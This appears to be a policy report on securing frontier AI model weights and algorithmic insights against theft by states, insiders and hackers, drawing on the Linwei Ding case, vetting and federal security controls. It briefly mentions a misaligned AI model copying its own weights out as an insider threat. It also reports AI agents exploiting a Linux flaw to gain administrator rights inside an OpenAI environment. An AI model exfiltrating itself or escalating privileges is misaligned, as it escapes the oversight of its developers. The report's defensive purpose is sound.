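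OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started sharing information about distillation, and CISA has published advice on detecting it. A bill proposed in the House in April 2026 would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models this way, with sanctions as a possible penalty. China rejects the allegations and has threatened countermeasures. Tom's Hardware cites a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, also used outputs from several other models, including one of Moonshot's, to create early training data for its own model.

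It is unclear how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, though some surely comes from their own research. If distillation accounts for much of the rest, blocking it would cause open models to fall further behind and make stealing weights more attractive. Developers that get better at preventing distillation may therefore also need to protect their weights better.

### What only the weights offer

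Thieves have the most reason to steal models that the developer has not released. Outsiders cannot distill these models because they cannot query them, and the four-month estimate compares only models that outsiders can test. Some unreleased models are considerably more capable than released ones. According to Metz, for example, the models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased OpenAI model that was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

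*AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate seems too high for a released model if open models are only four months behind. It is more plausible for an unreleased model with a large lead, but outsiders have little way of knowing how large such leads are.

A lead of a few months can also matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra could break into AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older, could not. An intelligence service that stole the newer model might gain an important advantage in hacking, even if a free model could do the same by the following spring. The advantage would be greatest against targets that had not yet improved their defences.

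The thief could also remove the model's safeguards and use it unobserved. Hackers who use a company's own service risk detection, as happened in 2025 to a group that Anthropic accused of using Claude for espionage. An open model offers the same privacy, so a stolen one is better for this purpose only if it is more capable.

Theft could also make distillation work better. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals. Someone with the weights could ask unlimited questions, see the model's full reasoning, avoid account bans, and train other models on the results. A Chinese AI company might therefore benefit from a stolen model without ever offering it to customers. It would still have to pay for computing, and the new model might contain clues to the source of its training data.

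### Discoveries that could weaken encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned of an ability that could make models particularly valuable to spies. AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries that affect "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA described the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, as a "significant threat".

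It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. These computers are still in development but could break many of the cryptographic methods now in use.

The public does not know what the AI companies found. Two days before the warning, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had made progress on mathematical problems behind post-quantum cryptography. But a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had reported it.

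Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal". Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption* reports that he advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two methods that protect much of the internet's traffic. He gave no details that would let outsiders check this.

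In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that this statement and the NSA's own warning addressed different questions. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and wait for a way to read them, so secrets that must last for decades may be at risk even if nobody can break the encryption today. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented the two statements as a disagreement, but Povolny's explanation makes more sense, since the NSA took part in both and its own warning was for networks that hold such secrets.

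A model that could find more weaknesses of this kind would be very valuable to an intelligence service with a large store of intercepted messages. Moving to better encryption protects new messages but not copies that spies already have. It is too early to say that current models can do this reliably. The public statements leave unclear how much of the work people did and whether the discoveries make any real message readable.

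A thief who wanted a particular discovery, however, would not need the model. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* says that hackers might steal new code-breaking methods directly from the AI companies. A description of such a method could fit in an email, so a limit designed to catch terabytes of weights would not stop its theft.

The same is true of ideas for training better models. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. He was sure people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*.

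## The people who have access to model weights

An employee can memorize a secret that fits in a few lines of code and take it out of the company. Some employees can also copy the model weights or switch off the systems that guard them. A state that wants the secrets or the weights therefore has good reason to look for employees it can use, as well as flaws in the software.

### Who can reach the weights

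Access depends more on a person's job than on their rank. Arrangements differ between companies, but these groups usually have some way to reach the weights or the systems around them:

- Researchers load weights to train a model further or to study its inner workings.
- Infrastructure engineers control the servers that hold readable weights while the model trains or answers customers.
- Security staff manage keys, permissions and logs, so a dishonest one could grant access and then delete the record of it.
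- Executives can approve exceptions to the rules, though they rarely need the files.
- Cloud and data-centre workers can touch the machines, which often belong to another company.
- Contractors may do several of these jobs, and the developer may know little about how their own employers vetted them.

Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft SL5 standard, also count an AI model with aims its developers did not intend as an insider threat, because it might try to copy its own weights to an outside system.

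A spy could learn a lot about a company's plans from its chief executive's mailbox, but a well-run company doesn't give its chief executive direct access to the weights. An administrator may be able to reset other people's passwords, give an account new permissions and turn off alarms. In the Salt Typhoon intrusions, one administrator account gave the intruders access to much of a telephone company's network.

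An executive's assistant often reads the executive's mail and calendar and sends messages in the executive's name. Someone who takes over the assistant's account gets much of the access that the executive's account would give, and may get several executives' mail. Colleagues are also used to doing what the assistant asks, such as adding a person to a meeting or sharing a document.

### How a state can use an employee

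Hijacking an account requires no cooperation from its owner, who may never find out. Hackers have attempted this at OpenAI by sending malicious emails to employees. TA419 impersonated an Anthropic employee, but its targets were outside the company. No public report describes a state using a hijacked account to obtain a frontier model's weights.

Recruitment usually involves money, a job or an appeal to loyalty. The supposed consultant who tried to pay a congressional aide could have made the same offer to an engineer. In the best-documented case at an AI developer, Linwei Ding took secrets from Google while working with Chinese start-ups. Prosecutors did not prove that the Chinese government had recruited him.

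A state can also threaten an employee's relatives who live within its reach. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) listed employees pressured into spying by authoritarian home countries as one of the dangers to AI companies, but named no case. Such pressure is hard for an employer to notice because the employee may have no debts and no grievance. The employee may be the only person who can report it, and probably won't if reporting it is likely to mean losing the job.

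Finally, a state can get an agent hired. Axios mentioned spies posing as employees, and Anthropic's share filing warned of people hired under false identities, but neither described a case at an AI developer. US prosecutors have charged North Koreans with using false identities to get remote jobs at American companies, mostly to earn money for their government. Those cases are good evidence that ordinary hiring checks can fail, but weaker evidence that an agent could get a job close to the weights, where a company should check more carefully.

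A company that catches a spy may prefer a quiet dismissal to a trial, so the public record could miss many cases. Small companies may not be looking for spies. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advised AI start-ups, told Axios in 2024 that some of them "just haven't thought about it at all". He recommended that they start by listing their secrets and everyone who has access to them.

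### The case of Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him access to confidential information about the chips, the software that ran them and the models they supported. He began uploading this information to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Before uploading it, he copied it into another program on his work laptop, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

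Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer. The job paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. In 2023 Ding founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and looked for investors. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google had many of the protections one would expect. It logged file transfers, required two-factor sign-in, limited access from China and compared where employees signed in with which doors they opened. Yet it did not notice the first year of uploads as they happened. It caught Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

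Google discovered the earlier uploads after 29 December, when it learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload. Security footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

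A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he stole more than two thousand pages. The indictment listed more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the figure at trial as more than 500. In closing arguments, Ding's lawyers said nothing showed that he meant to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

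In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but not those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme and on Zhisuan's plans to sell to state bodies. Both dated from late 2023, but the charges concerned files he took between May 2022 and April 2023.

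MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The defence had asked for three months of home confinement.

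The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan.

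Ding took trade secrets about chips and data centres, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights, which are much harder to copy unnoticed. Still, he hid a large theft for 19 months from a company that logged his transfers, and he was not especially careful. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although the judge called it "systematic, brazen" at sentencing. A trained agent in the same job could presumably have done more.

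### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call knowledge that makes AI models better or cheaper "algorithmic insights". The term covers ways to design and train a model, to improve it after the main training, and to run it efficiently. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with the latest methods would need an eighth as much computing power as one using two-year-old methods.

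A developer can keep weights on a few servers and watch every connection to them, but an insight may exist in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some insights are systems too complicated for anyone to memorise, while others take only a sentence or two to explain. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop thought even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

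The study lists 44 methods of attack in nine categories. The experts considered human threats, including employees who accidentally give something away at a conference or over dinner, highly feasible even for the weakest grade of attacker. This is believable, since overhearing a conversation takes no technical skill. The ratings are crude, because the researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no judgements into a five-point scale.

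Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to RAND's five grades of attacker. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good ordinary practice. ISL3 adds formal rules about who may know what, an insider threat programme and separate networks for different parts of the company. At ISL4 and ISL5, staff would work in isolated facilities and accept close vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation.

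The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. The insight levels build on the protection of weights, because someone who can study the weights may work out some of the methods behind them. A company can still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

Compartmentalisation slows research considerably, because researchers make progress partly by talking to colleagues about unfinished work. It also cannot erase what people already know. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, bans most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs must not use the old employer's trade secrets, but the line between a secret and general experience is often unclear.

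A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. However, the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use an insight, so insights are most useful to a rival AI developer. An intelligence service that wants to use a powerful model immediately would do better with the weights.

### What governments and private employers can check

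Governments have long required security clearances for employees who handle secrets. An American applicant fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and past employers. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to trust the person. Officials can withdraw the clearance later, so holders have a continuing reason to follow the rules.

A private company can copy only part of this, as the comparison below shows for the United States.

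| Measure | Government clearance | Private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Investigators use government records and interview people who know the applicant | May hire an outside firm if the applicant agrees; has no access to intelligence files |
| Continuous checks | Automated searches of criminal, financial and other records | Can monitor work accounts and devices; needs consent for most outside reports |
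| Foreign contacts and travel | Holders must report close continuing contacts and most foreign travel | Can ask for reports, within the limits of privacy and employment law |
| Lie-detector tests | Some agencies require them | Illegal in most cases |
| Lying about one's background | Can be a federal crime | Usually a reason for dismissal |
| Citizenship | Almost always required | Generally illegal to require unless a law or government contract demands it |

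California law makes confidential checks particularly difficult. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that an employer who orders an investigative report from an outside firm must disclose what the inquiry covers, get the applicant's written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A spy who reads the report would learn what the investigators know, but the right to a copy also lets honest applicants find mistakes, which is a good reason to have the law.

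A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with vetting among the ways national security agencies can support AI companies. The government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, but the applicant might then have no way to challenge an error. The government would also need to work faster, since the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing clearance and hiring procedures were too slow to bring in outside AI experts during a crisis.

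A background check in 2019 would probably not have stopped Ding, because the known evidence of his Chinese business ties dates from 2022 and later. Continuous checks would have been more likely to stop him. Google already prohibited employees from working for competitors, and Ding concealed that he was doing so. But he pitched his company to investors at a conference, where someone looking for undeclared business interests might have found him sooner.

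### Five sensitivity levels and the two-person rule

The draft SL5 standard would sort staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how much access they have to the most important models and infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest a private company could practically come to government clearances.

People at SenL-1 would go through basic checks and sign a standard confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, investigators would interview employees and people who know them. Monitoring would range from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest level to close observation of work on restricted systems at SenL-5. People at SenL-5, whom the draft calls custodians, would also face restrictions after leaving the company.

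Only custodians could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even someone at SenL-4 would need one. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Critical operations would also need approval from two people, and if the operation involved the weights, at least one would have to be a custodian. The company could enforce this by splitting a secret key so that neither person could use their part alone.

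The two-person rule is valuable because it does not depend on knowing who the spy is. A state that recruited one engineer would still need a second person to approve copying the weights. The rule also helps against hackers, who would have to take over two accounts instead of one.

However, the rule works only if the second person checks what they are approving. In the Ding case, a colleague, who was an intern according to Mint, scanned Ding's badge because he asked. Someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day could do a similar favour for a spy without realising it. Rotating the pairs makes it harder for two people to conspire. The rule also works only for actions that a computer or a locked door can block, so it can't stop an engineer from describing a training method from memory.

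Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. This is a good reason to prioritize the two-person rule, which still offers some protection when vetting fails.

### The costs of closer vetting

Close monitoring affects many innocent people. According to the US government's catalogue of security controls, which the draft standard builds on, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. But most people who quarrel with a colleague are not spies, and the catalogue warns that using personnel records to look for such signs raises serious privacy concerns.

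Because spies are rare, monitoring is likely to flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its monitoring catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people and probably both spies. These figures are invented, but almost any realistic ones would give a similar result. Being flagged should therefore lead to a careful inquiry, not dismissal. Limiting close monitoring to the few people who can move weights would reduce false alarms.

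Vetting can easily become discrimination by nationality. According to The Wire China, the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ended in 2022, brought mostly failed prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reports that a judge acquitted one of them, Anming Hu, after finding that he had made no definite attempt to deceive the government.

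Chhabria raised a similar worry about Ding's prosecution in April 2025, saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still upheld the theft convictions, and Law360 reports that he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. A citizen may sell secrets for money, and most foreign employees never will. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, but they do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, so a ban modelled on those rules would not have applied to him when he started copying files.

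Relatives in an authoritarian country make a person easier to pressure. Just Security recommends examining each person's contacts and conduct, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, and applying more scrutiny to more sensitive jobs. This is fairer than a ban and would probably catch more people like Ding, though employees with family abroad would still face more questions than their colleagues.

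A ban would also do a lot of harm. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the restriction after about two weeks. Researchers who expect to lose access to their work at short notice have a reason to move elsewhere, and China is actively recruiting.

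In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen its background investigation records on 21.5 million people. These included 1.8 million who had never applied for a clearance, mostly applicants' spouses and partners. The hackers also took about 5.6 million people's fingerprints. They had entered the network with a contractor's login.

James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, and Beijing denied responsibility. Whoever has the files can look up which officials had debts, used drugs or had relatives abroad, which could help a recruiter choose whom to approach and how. An AI company that thoroughly vetted everyone with access to its model weights would create a similar but much smaller file, which would also identify everyone who has that access.

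Leaving the files with the government would not remove this danger, since the government lost them in 2015. A company can limit the damage by collecting only what it needs for a decision, deleting most of it afterwards, and storing the rest away from its ordinary network.

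## Which everyday government security controls carry over to AI developers

Vetting and the two-person rule protect the few systems that hold the weights. Many recorded attacks began on less sensitive systems, such as an ordinary mailbox or a router running old software. Governments use routine controls to defend against such attacks on their unclassified networks, which hold sensitive but not officially secret information. An AI developer could adopt most of these controls without special buildings or new legal powers.

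### NIST SP 800-53 and its overlays

American agencies choose their controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has more than a thousand entries in 20 families, such as access control and personnel security. Most entries state a requirement in general terms, and many leave details to the organisation. For example, SI-2 requires organisations to install security updates and AU-11 requires them to keep logs, but each organisation sets its own time limits for both. NIST also offers three ready-made selections, called baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage.

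An overlay adapts the catalogue to a kind of system that the baselines don't fit. It can add or drop entries, fill in blanks and explain how a general requirement applies. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard as an overlay, partly so that organisations already using the catalogue could adopt it easily. Catalogue entry SI-7(15) requires an organisation to check the digital signatures of software it considers important. The draft applies this requirement to all code on the AI chips that handle the weights.

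The draft is an overlay, which shows only what differs from existing baselines, so it contains little about ordinary controls. But Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

NIST is preparing its own overlays for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including one for AI developers, and includes model weights among the things to protect. NIST changed the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order required departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The latest draft listed by the project dates from January 2026 and covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things. Until NIST finishes the overlay for AI developers, developers have to adapt the general catalogue themselves or rely on outside work such as RAND's.

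### Phishing-resistant sign-in

A hardware key or passkey contains a secret that it never sends to the website. When someone signs in, the site sends a random number, the browser adds the address of the open page, and the key signs both. On a relay phishing page the address is wrong, so even if the user is fooled, the key either does not sign or produces a signature that the real site rejects.

For officials whom spies are likely to target, CISA recommends hardware keys where feasible and passkeys otherwise, Cybersecurity Dive reports. US federal employees have long used smart cards that rely on similar cryptography, and in January 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to require phishing-resistant sign-in for their staff. The case for these methods rests more on how they work than on measured results from agencies. They protect only the sign-in, which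 Storm-0558 bypassed by forging tokens.

Hardware keys carry over almost unchanged for an AI developer's employees, and RAND includes them in SL2 for sensitive actions. However, programs use many of a developer's accounts, such as the one that starts a training job, and a program can't touch a hardware key. The developer has to protect those accounts in other ways, for example with passwords that expire within minutes.

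### Patching by deadline

Since 2021 CISA has kept a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used, and has required civilian agencies to fix them by set dates. These deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, which sets deadlines according to risk. One reason was that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks. Agencies now have to ask four questions about each flaw:

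- Can outsiders reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine or only partial control?

Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, which meet all four conditions, though Federal News Network reports that meeting three is enough. Agencies must also check whether someone got in before the fix. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* notes that a fix generally does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

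The directive also lets agencies put off less urgent work. In CISA's analysis of one large agency, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies*. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so it is too early to say whether they can. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" about a three-day deadline across more than a hundred agencies.

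There is good evidence that patching works. QTFY's attack on NASA failed because NASA had already installed the fix, and the phone attacks that Sekoia described did not work on phones with current software. But QTFY got into three Energy Department laboratories through zero-days, and patching deadlines don't protect against those because no fix exists yet.

AI developers can use CISA's public list, but they should be careful about copying the deadline formula. The servers that hold model weights should not be reachable from the internet, so a flaw in them would not meet the first condition. If the three-day deadline applies only to flaws that meet all four conditions, a developer following the same rule could allow more time to fix flaws in its most valuable machines than in its public website.

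The danger is realistic: AI agents reportedly used a Linux flaw to get full administrator's rights inside an OpenAI environment, according to SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*. The flaw, which CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in 2026, lets someone with limited access to a machine gain much greater control. A developer should therefore add a fifth question, whether the machine can reach the weights. It will sometimes have to interrupt a long training run to install an update, which costs money but much less than losing the model.

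### Zero trust and least privilege

Older networks often trusted any device already inside. Under zero trust, systems check the user, the device and the permission for every request, wherever it comes from. An intruder who takes over one laptop then has to pass another check to reach the next machine.

In January 2022, OMB gave civilian agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet a set of zero-trust goals. That autumn, officials said the largest agencies had met most of them. This is only modest evidence of better security, because it counts measures agencies reported completing, not attacks they stopped. CISA also publishes a model with four stages of progress: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. RAND expects an AI developer to move up one stage with each security level, from Traditional at SL1 to Optimal at SL4.

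Least privilege means giving each person and program only the rights they need for their work. Most of the public evidence for it comes from organisations that failed to apply it. For example, Salt Typhoon took over one powerful administrator's account, and Midnight Blizzard used a forgotten test application. Narrower rights would have left both groups with much less to steal, though they would not have kept either group out.

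Both principles are harder to apply at an AI developer than in a typical government office. A benefits officer needs much the same records every week, so an agency can define the job's permissions once. A researcher may need a different dataset, a colleague's unfinished code and hundreds of chips within hours. If each request takes two days to approve, researchers will ask for broad permanent rights or share accounts, and the company may end up less secure than before. Automatically granting access that expires after a few hours would probably work better for most code and data.

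Weights need stricter treatment. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access them. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number drastically, for example to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting more people use the weights through software that makes copying them difficult. A researcher could then run experiments on a model without being able to download it. This seems best for most researchers, though the engineers who maintain that software would still need deeper access.

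### Keeping logs and searching them

Logs record events such as sign-ins, file transfers and changes to permissions. The best evidence from government that they help is the State Department's discovery of Storm-0558, which depended on detailed logs and an alert staff had written to search them. Logs are of little use when nobody acts on them, as Google found with Linwei Ding's uploads.

A 2021 policy required US agencies to keep logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage, according to *OMB M-26-14* by the security company GuidePoint Security. It says that storage costs "ballooned" and that most agencies never reached the policy's highest level. In May 2026, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* abolished those requirements because keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved impractical or too expensive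 for most agencies.

Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. They must also monitor for unusual activity in real time and be able to investigate afterwards who did what and how much data was affected. OMB grades progress partly by what share of the required types of logging produce useful alerts. The third of its four levels, which agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA publishing technical guidance, requires at least 70%. OMB's storage requirements are less clear, because the same level requires only three months of searchable logs, while the minimum is six.

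Some recorded intrusions have lasted longer than a year. Ding made his first upload 19 months before Google learned of his start-up, and Salt Typhoon may have been inside some telephone companies for longer. A developer that kept its logs for a year could discover such an intruder and still be unable to work out how they got in or what they took first.

An AI developer can do better, because relatively few of its systems should handle the weights. It could keep the logs from those systems for many years and be more selective elsewhere. Unusual activity is harder to spot on research clusters, where people legitimately move terabytes between machines, so an alert based on size alone would go off constantly. The developer would need to look for large transfers to unfamiliar destinations, or for new copies of weight files.

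Security staff can also misuse or delete logs. At OMB's highest level, agencies need two approvals to retire old logs, which would make it harder for one dishonest administrator to erase evidence. Developers should copy this rule, especially because logs of a public AI service may include customers' private conversations.

### Phones and encrypted messaging

After Salt Typhoon broke into telephone companies, CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) gave advice to "highly targeted" people, mainly senior officials and politicians. CISA told them to assume that others could intercept or manipulate anything passing between their phones and the internet. MeriTalk lists the eight general practices:

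- Use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which nobody but the sender and recipient can read.
- Turn on phishing-resistant sign-in.
- Stop using text messages to receive sign-in codes.
- Use a password manager.
- Set a PIN with the phone company, which makes it harder for someone else to take over the number.
- Install updates regularly.
- Choose the manufacturer's latest phone.
- Avoid personal VPNs, services that route all of a phone's traffic through another company.

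CISA released version 2.0 of its mobile security guidance on 24 November 2025, according to Captain Compliance's *CISA’s Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*. By then, spies were targeting users of the encrypted apps CISA had recommended. National Law Review describes an alert about malicious QR codes that connect a victim's messaging account to the attacker's device. CISA also warned that securing a phone does not protect its user from being tricked, according to TechChannel News' *CISA updates security guidance amid growing spyware and phishing tactics*.

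Later attacks support this. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) describes hackers who pose as Signal's support staff and ask for verification codes, PINs and backup recovery keys. With a recovery key, they can read old messages as well as take over the account. The key still works if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, unless the victim generates a new key. The hackers broke into individual accounts without breaking the encryption, so CISA's original advice remains sound for conversations that a phone company could otherwise intercept.

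An AI developer can give its employees the same advice almost word for word. It needs different criteria for who counts as highly targeted, since an engineer with access to the weights may have no public profile. The company could give highly targeted employees managed phones, whose settings and updates it controls, and refuse access to any phone with outdated software. Managing everyone's personal phone would be more intrusive and protect the weights less.

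Encrypted messaging can also prevent an employer from reading staff messages, in which case the company cannot search them for leaks or use them to reconstruct an intrusion. A sensible approach would be to keep confidential work in the company's own monitored chat system and use encrypted apps for calls and messages that would otherwise go over the telephone network.

### Briefings on foreign approaches

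Governments brief staff on how foreign spies make contact and whom to tell about it, but there is little evidence that this works. The congressional aide and Alex Engler both escaped by asking someone else about a suspicious approach, which is what a briefing would tell people to do. However, neither case shows that a briefing was the reason they asked.

RAND includes basic security training at SL1, regular training at SL2 and a programme for reporting risks at SL3. The content would have to change for AI researchers, because they often hear from strangers who want to recruit them, invite them to conferences or discuss a paper, and nearly all are genuine. Telling researchers to be suspicious of strangers would therefore be useless. A briefing could instead describe specific warning signs, such as generous pay for vague consulting work, and ask researchers to verify a sender through a phone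 number or account they already know.

Employees also need to believe that reporting an approach will not count against them, especially if they have relatives in an authoritarian country.

### One phishing attempt, step by step

Suppose an engineer maintains the servers that run an AI company's models. She receives an email from someone posing as a well-known researcher, who asks for comments on a draft paper. The company's filter lets the email through because it contains no link or attachment. If a recent briefing has made her cautious, she writes to the researcher at an address she already has and the attempt fails, but on a busy day she might reply to the email.

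The next email has what looks like a link to a shared folder, but it opens a fake sign-in page that relays everything she types. Her phone and laptop are fully up to date, but this does not help because the page does not exploit a software flaw. Her hardware key does protect her, because it will not produce a usable signature for the wrong address.

The hackers could still succeed if the company accepts a weaker login method as a fallback. They could use the page to tell her that her key is faulty and ask for a one-time code, which they could then relay. The company can prevent this by accepting only another hardware key as a replacement, or by making people who lose their key prove their identity in person. Both are inconvenient, but exempting senior staff would leave some of the accounts most useful to hackers vulnerable.

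If the hackers do get a session, a company that uses zero trust may still be able to stop them by requiring proof that the request comes from one of its own laptops. Checking the apparent location is not enough, because hackers can connect through a hijacked device near the victim, as QTFY's customers did. A secret key stored in the laptop's hardware is much harder to fake. Without such a check, the hackers can probably open her mail and chat.

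Least privilege limits the damage hackers can do after they take over an employee's everyday account. If that account can also administer the model servers, the hackers are dangerously close to the weights. If she needs a separate account with its own hardware key for that work, they have only her messages, though these may describe how the servers work and name the colleagues who run them. The hackers may then try to use a known flaw to get further into the network, which prompt patching can help prevent.

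Logs may reveal the intrusion at any point after the sign-in. An alert could go off, for example, when her account is active on her laptop and an unknown machine at the same time. If someone is watching, the company could end the session within minutes. If the hackers quietly read a few emails from a nearby IP address, the company may not notice for months. The logs would then mainly help it work out what they read and which of her contacts to warn.

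The hardware key is the most valuable control in this example, but it would have done little if the hackers had stolen her session cookie from an outdated phone, a theft that only updates would have prevented.

### Why agencies with these rules still had breaches

Federal agencies were already under the 2021 patching and logging rules when hackers read officials' email in 2023 and entered the Energy Department's laboratories in 2024. The rules did not cover the causes of either breach. Microsoft had lost control of a signing key in the first case, and the hackers used zero-day vulnerabilities in the second. An AI developer that relies on another company's cloud or security products is exposed to the same kinds of failure.

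The rules also have gaps. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) covers civilian executive-branch agencies but not national security systems or Congress. A developer could easily create similar gaps by exempting a newly acquired company or a research group with an urgent deadline, or by forgetting an old test account, as Microsoft did.

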